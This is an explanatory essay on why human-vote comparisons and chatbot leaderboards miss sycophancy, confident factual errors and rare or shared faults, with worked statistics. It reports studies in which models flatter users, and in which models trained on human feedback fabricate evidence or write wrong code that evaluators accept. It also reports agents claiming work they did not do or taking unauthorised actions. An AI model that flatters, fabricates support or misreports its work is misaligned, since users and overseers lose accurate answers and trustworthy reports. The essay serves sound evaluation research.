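Preference training has had uneven effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 learned from its preference model, but others did not. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training on three sets of sycophancy tests. Most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from preferences. That stage increased it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human votes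 are therefore probably not the main source of sycophancy in those models, although votes that mildly reward it are unlikely to remove it.

### Can a ranking leave out flattery?

Prolific proposes correcting for this with a second ranking, called the "taste board", which estimates how strong each model would be without any advantage from sycophancy, length or unfounded confidence. The result is almost identical to the ordinary ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, but some models change places. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rises from ninth to sixth. Prolific calls the board experimental and advises readers to trust the direction of these shifts more than their size.

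The main weakness of this method is that it relies on a language model to score the features that the ranking removes, so it can only remove flattery that the model recognises. If the model missed the gap in the café owner's budget, it might treat answer A's praise as a fair assessment and rate the answer as effective. Prolific's own work gives some reason for caution about such scores. When Prolific had a language model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into new features, those features made its predictions slightly worse.

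Outsiders cannot easily check the scores, because Prolific keeps the conversations private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells access to study participants. On a sales page titled *For gaps that automation can't fix*, it offers developers access to people chosen for their judgement, who can tell them whether a model's output is "good, or just liked".

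## Can evaluators tell when an answer is wrong?

People who want the truth can still vote for a wrong answer because they don't notice that it is wrong. Suppose the café owner asks whether she has to register for sales tax. One model answers no, using a threshold that the government has since lowered, and the other answers yes, using the current one. She isn't looking for flattery, and she knows that at least one model is wrong because they disagree. But unless she looks up the rule, she can only guess which, and her guess counts as much toward the win rate as an accountant's vote.

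Voters notice some errors, but they also seem to reward answers for sounding right. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied votes on maths and logic questions, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Language models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and the researchers measured which scores best predicted the votes. Correctness was among the best predictors, and so was plausibility, which they define as sounding right regardless of truth.

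### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that confident wording hides errors. The researchers had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers authoritative and persuasive, and others cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

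| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers saw a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be false.

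A simple calculation shows what this could do to a side-by-side comparison. Suppose evaluators reject an answer if they see an error in it, and toss a coin if they see errors in both answers or in neither. If *e* is the share of a model's answers in which they see an error, then:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{e_B - e_A}{2}$$

An authoritative model would win 44% of its comparisons with a cautious one based on the researchers' error rates. It would win 52% based on the crowdworkers' rates, even though it makes about twice as many errors.

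The researchers' sample was split across five styles of answer, so each of their percentages is based on only about 60 answers. The differences between their three figures could partly be due to chance, but the gap between those figures and the crowdworkers' is too large to be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the errors that one group of crowdworkers marked with the overall scores that another group gave. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In *Style Over Substance*, first circulated in 2023, Wu and Aji similarly found that, among answers with deliberate flaws, evaluators rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Anybody can see that an answer is short, but finding a false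 statement takes knowledge or research.

These experiments used models that are now several generations old. Current models make fewer factual errors, but the remaining errors are not necessarily easier to see. Evaluators also still seem to favour confident answers, since Prolific thought it necessary to remove the advantage of unfounded confidence from its "taste board".

### Too little time to check

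In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked evaluators only whether answers were correct and paid them more for being right, so taste is unlikely to explain the evaluators' mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot on human preferences.

In one task, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions about a long passage. Each question had two possible answers, and a model chose one and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

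The evaluators judged answers that each model gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | False positive rate before | After | All judgements that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, a preference model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
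| Passage questions, a preference model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators were as careful as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. But the trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. On the passage questions, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The wrong programs became harder to read, yet they often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed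 only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training had caused much of this. The training software cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The preference model was never given the passages, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the first set-up with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

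Wen and colleagues replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that such cuts are common in training software. They had withheld the passages on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. Many evaluators do lack that time, but a developer that wanted accurate answers would normally let the model read the text it was asked about. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does to a model.

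The study is better evidence about how well evaluators spot wrong answers. They had the complete passages, yet they accepted 30 to 47% of the wrong answers even before the disputed training. Those rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which may have been harder than average. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody has measured how well people judge the model's answers after the corrected training.

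Some evaluators may have no settled judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey questions when they have no real opinion, and that time pressure encourages snap judgements. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Harmfulness is partly a matter of values, so the figure may not apply to factual questions. But a voter who can't tell which tax answer is right may also pick one, even when there is a "tie" button.

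### Steps the evaluator cannot see

Extra time and expertise do little to help evaluators find a fault if the answer contains no evidence of it. A model may tell the café owner that it checked the tax threshold on a government website. That claim reads the same whether or not the model visited the site, and if the figure is right, even an accountant would find nothing wrong. Evaluators face the same problem when a model says it searched the web but actually did a calculation.

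This problem also arises in the theory of training. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training on human feedback can lead to deception when evaluators see only part of what happened. Such evaluators may reward a model equally for doing the work and for making it look done.

Evaluators have even less evidence when they judge agents, which carry out long tasks and then report back. Someone who asked an agent to fix a program may read only its closing summary. Arena introduced an index in October 2026 that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by agents, according to its *Product Changelog*. To spot these faults reliably, an evaluator would need a record of what the agent did.

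### Errors that users never mention

Outside formal tests, developers learn about errors partly from users' complaints, corrections and thumbs feedback. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how often users give any such sign, using 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. This public collection comes from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their anonymised conversations be published. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user reacted, and in the other 9% the user reacted to some failures but missed others.

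In one frequent pattern, the "confidence trap", the model confidently gives wrong information and the user accepts it. This pattern alone appeared in more conversations than there were visible failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users often find out quickly that a program doesn't work.

The 79% includes failures that users noticed but didn't complain about, so it isn't the share they overlooked. In the most common pattern, the "walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they wanted and without complaining. A useless answer therefore counts as an invisible failure even if the user recognises it at once and closes the window. In nearly two-thirds of the conversations, the user sent only one message, before there was any answer to object to. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

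The labels are also uncertain. Potts and Sudhof reviewed some conversations by hand, but found that checking even one thoroughly could take extensive research, so they used language models to label them. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations directly, they agreed on 86% of the failure labels. When they read only a short report of warning signs that language models had found, they agreed on 94%, and the researchers chose this method. But reading the same report is bound to increase agreement, and neither model can find an error that the report leaves out.

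The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Potts and Sudhof sent 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to see whether they still fail in this way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to less than 10%. However, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, including its own, and may have repeated its mistakes when grading.

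Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. This adds little evidence that users let errors pass, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could have objected to them. The 50% figure from the longer conversations is better evidence, but it comes from the old models.

### Experts, tools and AI assistance

Expertise alone is not enough to catch wrong answers. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew Python and could run the programs, but they accepted many wrong ones. They typically wrote a handful of simple tests, whereas the benchmark had an average of 34 per problem, written by people with no time limit. The correct answers to the passage questions also came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Careful people with enough time can evidently settle such questions. But the researchers did not vary the time limit, so we can't tell from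 the experiment how much more time the evaluators would have needed.

When Hosking and colleagues carefully checked the facts themselves, they found about five times as many errors in ordinary answers as the crowdworkers had. The comparison doesn't show whether knowledge, time or motivation made the difference. The researchers suggested using trained and well-paid evaluators but did not test this. A developer could hardly check millions of votes this way, but it could check a few hundred answers on subjects where errors are harmful.

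Asking evaluators to look for specific errors is cheaper. In Hosking and colleagues' study, going through a list of possible errors first made people give the errors they found more weight in their overall scores. But the list did not make them good at finding errors, since the crowdworkers who missed most of the false statements had used it too.

This may be why scoring accuracy separately from other qualities has had mixed results. Wu and Aji found that separate scores significantly improved evaluations by language models, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those by crowdworkers. Separate scores can still give a developer useful detail. When Li and colleagues ranked models on each quality, GPT-4 placed below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on arithmetic in one set of questions, despite its stronger overall record.

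Language models can also help people judge answers, for example by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or debating each other in front of the evaluator. Evaluators most need help with subtle, misleading errors. In 2024, Wen and colleagues listed several studies of such methods, but noted that most had not tested them on errors of this kind.

Language models also have biases. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that models used as judges weighted style more heavily than factual accuracy and safety, so it is safer to ask a model to flag a specific doubtful claim than to choose the winner. If it flags the tax threshold as possibly out of date, the café owner can look it up.

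### Correcting for length and formatting

Ranking sites have mostly tried a statistical repair. It leaves the votes as they are and estimates how strong each model would look if both answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Chatbot Arena by adding terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

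Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, *z* depends on the difference divided by the combined length. An extra 20 tokens therefore matter much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249. The figures for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit of *z* is a standard deviation, as is usual in such models, an answer longer by that amount would beat an equally strong rival about 56% of the time.

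The correction lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has since adopted the method, correcting its own ranking for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

Arena later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted answers by tone, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

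These corrections make it harder for a developer to climb the ranking by making every answer longer or more cheerful, but they may not make the ranking more accurate. LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers can be better, for instance when they explain their reasoning, so correcting for length may take away credit that a model deserved. LMSYS also did not report any test of whether the new ranking matched the models' factual accuracy better than the old one.

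The correction also cannot detect factual errors. If the two models answer the café owner's tax question in equally long, plain paragraphs, every *z* is zero, so if she guesses wrong, the corrected ranking still counts her vote as a win for the model that gave the outdated threshold.

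## Whose questions and whose votes are counted?

Every win rate depends on which questions people asked and who judged the answers. Even careful voters can give a misleading result if they ask about programming while most of the chatbot's users want advice, or if they prefer different answers than those users do.

### What people ask chatbots

The best public figures on everyday use come from developers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Over the whole study period, tutoring made up 10.2% of messages, how-to advice 8.5% and programming 4.2%. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9%, but that is about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volume.

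Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a broader category, which covers conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. About 38,000 of 639,000 conversations, or 6%, fell into it. Health and careers each accounted for roughly a quarter of these, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The café owner's request would count as personal guidance in this study, but might count as how-to advice or critique of a text under OpenAI's scheme. The two percentages therefore don't show that Claude's users ask for more personal advice than ChatGPT's.

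These categories matter because a model can behave well in one and badly in another. Anthropic's automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship advice made up about seven in every 1,000 Claude conversations, so a test with a typical mix of questions would contain very little of it.

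Public voting sites seem to attract a different mix of questions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe Chatbot Arena's questions as centred on coding and other tasks. A later release of Arena data contains 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), its labels include mathematics, creative writing, instruction following and code. None of those labels would identify a question about whether to leave a partner, so a developer relying on them could not tell how often such questions came up.

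Messages from people in distress are even harder to count. Neither usage study has a category for them, and the ChatGPT study excluded deleted conversations, users under 18, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. If people are more likely to delete conversations about a crisis than other conversations, the published figures understate how common crisis conversations are.

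Comparisons also rarely include long-running projects. If the café owner has worked on her plan with one chatbot for months, two anonymous models picked at random won't have that history unless she pastes it in. Paid studies have similar limits. Conversations in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset, averaged 3.4 turns, and the researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. This was meant to keep length from influencing the ratings, although longer answers still tended to score higher. Fifty words are too few to go through a budget line by line.

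### Asking as a judge

People usually open ChatGPT because they need something, but someone who has agreed to judge two models may have to invent a question. Potts and Sudhof wanted to study natural conversations, so they avoided data from comparison sites, which put people in the role of an evaluator, sometimes an adversarial one. They thought this led to very different conversations, though they did not measure the difference.

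PRISM provides some evidence of how much instructions affect what people ask chatbots. In late 2023, 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries talked to 21 models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations, two under each of three instructions: ask about anything, ask about something that reflects your values, or ask about something controversial. People who could ask about anything tended to choose recipes, travel and popular culture. They asked more about relationships, job searches and religion when the instruction was about values, and more about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict when it was about controversy.

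PRISM had no comparison group of people using a chatbot for their own purposes, so it can't show how closely "ask about anything" resembles everyday use. But it does show that a sentence of instructions can change the mix of topics, and that people asked to test a chatbot may keep to safe subjects unless someone invites personal ones. They may also avoid personal subjects for privacy. Arena publishes part of its data, including prompts, so a visitor who knows this may not want to paste in a real budget or describe a real marriage.

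The role may also affect how people vote. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Arena's votes with PRISM and another set of human ratings. Raters in those two datasets favoured polite answers and answers that raised ethical considerations, but Arena's voters showed little or no such preference. Movva et al., in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that Arena's users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples before training, the model was much safer and kept its general ability.

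Someone testing a model's limits may count any refusal as a failure, while a parent choosing a chatbot for the family may not. But PRISM's participants also scored refusals lower, so the dislike of refusals is not limited to Arena or to people who set out to test models.

### Who votes

Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the share of each. Chiang and colleagues reported that by January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 people, or fewer than three each on average, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that people select themselves twice, first by deciding to visit the site and then by deciding whether to vote. Visitors who get a useful answer and leave without voting have no effect on the ranking.

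Paid studies give researchers more control over who takes part. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and smaller groups elsewhere. But everyone spoke English and was recruited through the same site, and the full sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

A sample that represents a country may not represent a chatbot's users. Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of ChatGPT messages from adults, a far larger share than a census-matched sample would give them. A developer has to decide whether it wants the opinions of the public, of its users, or of its users weighted by how much they use the product.

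Thumbs feedback comes from actual users, but only from those who choose to give it. On Claude's website, pressing either button shares the conversation with Anthropic. Some people may therefore avoid rating conversations about private subjects, which would leave personal advice underrepresented here too.

### How much groups disagree

In PRISM, the ranking of models depended on both the subject and the voters. The open model Zephyr 7B did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could choose any subject, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also gave quite different rankings, so chance may explain some of these shifts.

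When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than in PRISM. The people, the questions, the incentives and PRISM's limit on answer length may all have contributed. These differed at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

The models in PRISM are now old, but its findings about combining people's preferences don't depend on the models' quality. PRISM simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group included only white Americans, its choice worked well for the population on average but left non-white participants worse off. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the people who saw it beside other models.

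Later data show similar disagreements. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists pairs of models on Arena whose winner changes with the language of the conversation, for example between English, Chinese, Polish and Russian. In HUMAINE, age, country, education and ethnicity explain only about 1% of the variation in individual judgments, yet Prolific found that some models rank three to four places higher in one country than in the other.

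Voters can also want an answer that no model offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each everyday request, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. A grieving person, for example, might prefer religious or secular comfort. Preferences varied widely within each country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers leaned consistently towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants' preferences fell within the range the models covered.

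If both models give the grieving person secular comfort, the vote can't show whether they wanted something else. The researchers' fairly simple remedy was to ask one model for four answers that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. This works for collecting training data, but a comparison of two finished models has to use the answers those models give.

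### Votes without an opinion behind them

Some votes may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer from someone who has no real opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The café owner's vote is a non-attitude if she has no view on which of two greetings is better but votes anyway. Her preference is constructed if she prefers the warmer answer when she thinks about encouragement and the stricter one when she thinks about money.

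The researchers looked in PRISM for people who had rated the same answer more than once, on a scale of 1 to 100. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers examined 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and only one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

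These examples show that such ratings exist, but not how common they are. The researchers selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, and sorted them by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. Their estimate of the share of similar pairs of items in PRISM that are inconsistent is 20% in the main results but 55% in a later check with the same similarity threshold. Ratings on a scale may also be less stable than choices. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude one every time.

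Random votes do limited damage to a win rate. If a share *u* of voters toss a coin and the rest have a preference margin of δ, the result is:

$$\text{observed win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + (1-u)\,\delta$$

If 20% of votes were random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 58%, and the same model would still win. The distortion is worse when people without an opinion lean one way, for instance towards the answer on the left or the more confident one. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a lean in a separate dataset on harmful requests, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others. Collecting more votes would not remove that bias.

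Their cheapest remedy is to show raters 5 to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest rewording some items to see whether the judgement changes, and offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option without penalising raters who use it. A "tie" button is a poor substitute, because raters may press it either when they find two answers equally good or when they can't tell which is better.

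Paid studies could easily adopt all of this. Public sites could add an "unsure" button, but repeated items would be of little use to them. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, and the average Arena visitor had cast fewer than three votes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent ratings produces better preference models.

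### How the mix of questions changes a win rate

An overall win rate is an average of the win rates in each category, weighted by how often the category occurs. Suppose a new model has become worse at personal advice and users notice, so it wins only 20% of those comparisons but 52% of all others. Personal advice makes up 2% of the test but 10% of real conversations.

| Category | New model's win rate | Share of test | Share of real use |
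|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Everything else | 52% | 98% | 90% |
| **Overall win rate** | | **51.4%** | **48.8%** |

The new model beats the old one in the test but would lose with the real mix of questions. If it had also won 52% of the comparisons on personal advice, both totals would be 52%. Its much lower win rate in that category therefore reduces its total by 0.6 percentage points in the test and 3.2 in real use.

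A developer that knows each category's share of real use can correct the test result by reweighting the votes. Each vote's weight is its category's share of real use divided by that category's share of the test. Here, every vote on personal advice counts five times (10% ÷ 2%) and every other vote about 0.92 times (90% ÷ 98%), which brings the overall result to 48.8%. The same method can correct for too many voters from one country or age group.

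Reweighting also magnifies the random error in categories with few votes. A test with 1,000 votes would contain only 20 on personal advice. If the new model won four of them, its true win rate in that category could plausibly be between 8% and 42%. The corrected overall result could then be between about 47.6% and 51%, even if the developer knew the other win rate exactly. Because that range includes 50%, the developer would need more votes on personal advice to find out which model is better.

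A more serious problem arises if people like the fault. Suppose the new model flatters people who ask for advice and therefore wins 60% of those comparisons instead of 20%. Its overall win rate is then 52.2% in the test and 52.8% after reweighting. Reweighting correctly measures what users prefer, but it also makes the flattering model look better.

Reweighting votes can't correct for kinds of conversation that are missing from the test. If a test contains no messages from people in distress, the formula would have to divide by their share of the test, which is zero. Conversations can also be missing within a category. Twenty invented questions about quitting a job may be labelled "personal advice", but multiplying the votes on them by five does not show how the model would answer a woman who pastes in her own budget and is about to resign. A developer has to collect such conversations deliberately,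 by recruiting people who face these decisions or by using real messages that users have agreed to share.

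## Could a comparison reveal a rare fault, or one that both models share?

A fault that affects one answer in a thousand hardly changes a win rate, even if users hate it, and a fault that both models share equally doesn't change it at all. The win rate wouldn't reveal either fault to the developer, even if the mix of questions were perfect and voters recognised every bad answer.

### How many votes a comparison needs

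Even when two models are equally popular, the measured win rate varies a little by chance. The typical variation, called the standard error, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is five percentage points with 100 votes and half a point with 10,000. A real difference is hard to detect unless it is clearly larger than this.

Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. They also want high power, meaning a good chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For 90% power, the preference margin δ has to be about 3.24 times the standard error, which gives the rule in Lee's paper for the number of votes *n*, leaving out ties:

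$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

In Lee's example, a model with a win rate of 56% has a margin of 0.06, so the test needs about 731 votes. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Prolific's adjusted figures imply a 53% win rate for a noticeably more flattering answer, which would take about 2,900 votes to detect.

Lee applied the rule to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes each. Most were easy to tell apart. The median margin was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But six of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin of 0.072 takes 506 votes to detect. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured questions, three of 15 pairs were that close, and their median margin of 0.037 takes 1,878 votes. Successive versions of one chatbot are more likely to resemble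 these close pairs than the typical pair.

Public datasets often have too few votes per pair for such comparisons. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes an Arena dataset with 140,000 votes on more than 1,200 pairs, or roughly 115 per pair. By Lee's rule, that many votes can reliably detect only a win rate of about 65% or more.

A ranking reduces uncertainty by combining a model's votes against all its opponents, but doesn't eliminate it. In an autumn 2026 version of Arena's text ranking, the leader had 1,526 points, give or take 10, from 4,273 votes. Arena shows the remaining uncertainty as a range of possible ranks, which for the leader was first to third, and treats models whose ranges overlap as tied.

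### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

In the example at the start, 44 people chose the new model and 36 chose the old one, a win rate of 55%. With only 80 decisive votes, that result is compatible with any true win rate between about 44% and 66%. The new model may be clearly better than the old one, equal to it, or clearly worse.

Larger tests can miss real differences too. If a model's true win rate is 56%, a test with 200 votes will miss its advantage about 60% of the time. Lee therefore recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin and check whether the full test can include enough votes. The pilot gives only a rough estimate, since the standard error with 50 votes is about seven percentage points.

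To show that two models are about equal, a developer must first decide what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough votes to rule out a larger one. Ruling out a win rate more than two percentage points from 50% takes about 2,400 votes, even if the votes split evenly. That result would show only that people like the two models about equally.

### One harmful answer in a thousand

Imagine that a new model is exactly as good as the old one, except that it gives a harmful answer to one message in 1,000. Voters recognise the harm and reject that answer every time. The new model wins half of the other 999 comparisons, so its win rate is:

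$$0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 0 = 49.95\%$$

With a margin δ of 0.0005, Lee's rule gives about 10.5 million votes, more than the 9.2 million in Arena's entire text ranking of November 2026. No single model in the ranking had more than about 195,000.

Reading the answers takes far less work. If someone reads *N* randomly chosen answers from a model with a fault in a share *q* of them, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

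$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

With *q* at one in 1,000, about 3,000 answers give a 95% chance. At a minute per answer, that is 50 hours of reading.

| Share of answers with the fault | New model's win rate | Votes needed to detect the difference | Answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 1,050 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | 105,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.95% | 10.5 million | 2,995 |
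| 1 in 10,000 | 49.995% | 1.05 billion | 29,956 |

To find a fault that is ten times rarer, the reader needs ten times as many answers, but the comparison needs a hundred times as many votes because a vote records only which model won. A loss caused by a harmful answer looks the same as a loss caused by a dull one. In 3,000 votes, the fault would reduce the new model's wins by 1.5 on average, while chance alone typically changes them by about 27.

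A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect 10.5 million votes. But real models always differ in other ways too. If the new model also had a slightly nicer style and won 50.1% of the harmless comparisons, its overall win rate would be 50.05%. The 10.5 million votes would then probably show that the new model was better.

The calculation also assumes that voters reject the harmful answer. If half of them choose it because they don't notice the harm, the new model's win rate is exactly 50% and no number of votes will reveal the fault. If they always choose it because they like it, the win rate rises to 50.05%.

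Reading answers can also miss faults. Someone who recognises only half of the harmful answers needs to read about 6,000 instead of 3,000, and someone who never recognises them gains nothing from reading more. Finding no fault in 3,000 answers suggests that its prevalence is below about one in 1,000, but about three times in four, such a check would miss a fault that occurs in one answer in 10,000. According to Chatterji and colleagues, people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even that rarer fault could occur about 260,000 times a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that replaying real conversations with a new model, the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), also becomes less informative when faults are rare enough.

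Many faults are much more common. Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. At that rate, a reader who could recognise sycophancy would need to read only about 32 such conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Rarity is therefore not the main reason comparisons miss it.

### Putting the votes where the fault is

A comparison needs far fewer votes if the developer knows which type of message leads to harmful answers. If all the harmful answers occur in one type that makes up 1% of messages, the new model gives a harmful answer to one in ten messages of that type. It then wins 45% of comparisons on that type, so about 1,050 votes on those messages are enough.

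Lee analyses a two-stage test for developers who don't know which types of message reveal a difference between the models. The first stage collects a few votes on every type, and the second collects the rest on the types where the models seem to differ most. This works when the difference is large and concentrated in a few types. Lee proves that when many types each contribute a little, as they mostly did on Arena and MT-Bench, no method of distributing the votes does substantially better than following the natural mix of messages.

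The first stage could easily miss the fault in this example. With 100 types of message, Lee's guideline gives about 46 votes for each type. On the faulty type, the new model would win only about two fewer votes than expected, and chance alone typically changes the count by three or four.

### Faults that cancel out

If both models praise the café owner's budget and neither mentions the rent, she will vote for whichever answer she finds more helpful or better written, so the omission won't affect the result. If voters reject a harmful answer when the other is harmless, and otherwise choose at random, the win rate depends only on the difference between the two models' rates of harmful answers. Two models with the same rate will tie, whether that rate is 1% or 30%.

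Shared faults like this are easy to find. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), a member of Arena's staff, describes BullshitBench, a test of about 155 questions that make no sense. One example is how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style, and how much from the length of its variable names. In a good answer, the model objects to the question. Gostev reports that the GPT and Gemini models he tested went along with the nonsense about half the time. Arena reported in March 2026 that the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% among more than 80 models. When two models both accept a nonsensical question, a voter who hasn't spotted the problem can only choose whichever answer is more convincing.

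A new version of a chatbot is especially likely to share faults with the version it replaces, because developers often build one from the other. A fault can also grow slowly from release to release. Suppose each of ten updates adds one percentage point to the share of harmful answers, and voters reject every harmful answer. Each update would win 49.5% of its comparisons with the previous version, and a developer would need about 105,000 votes to detect the difference. Compared with the original model, the tenth update would win 45%, and about 1,050 votes would be enough. Keeping an old version for comparison makes slow changes much easier to detect, although it can't reveal a fault the original model already had.

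### Changes that a ranking cannot show

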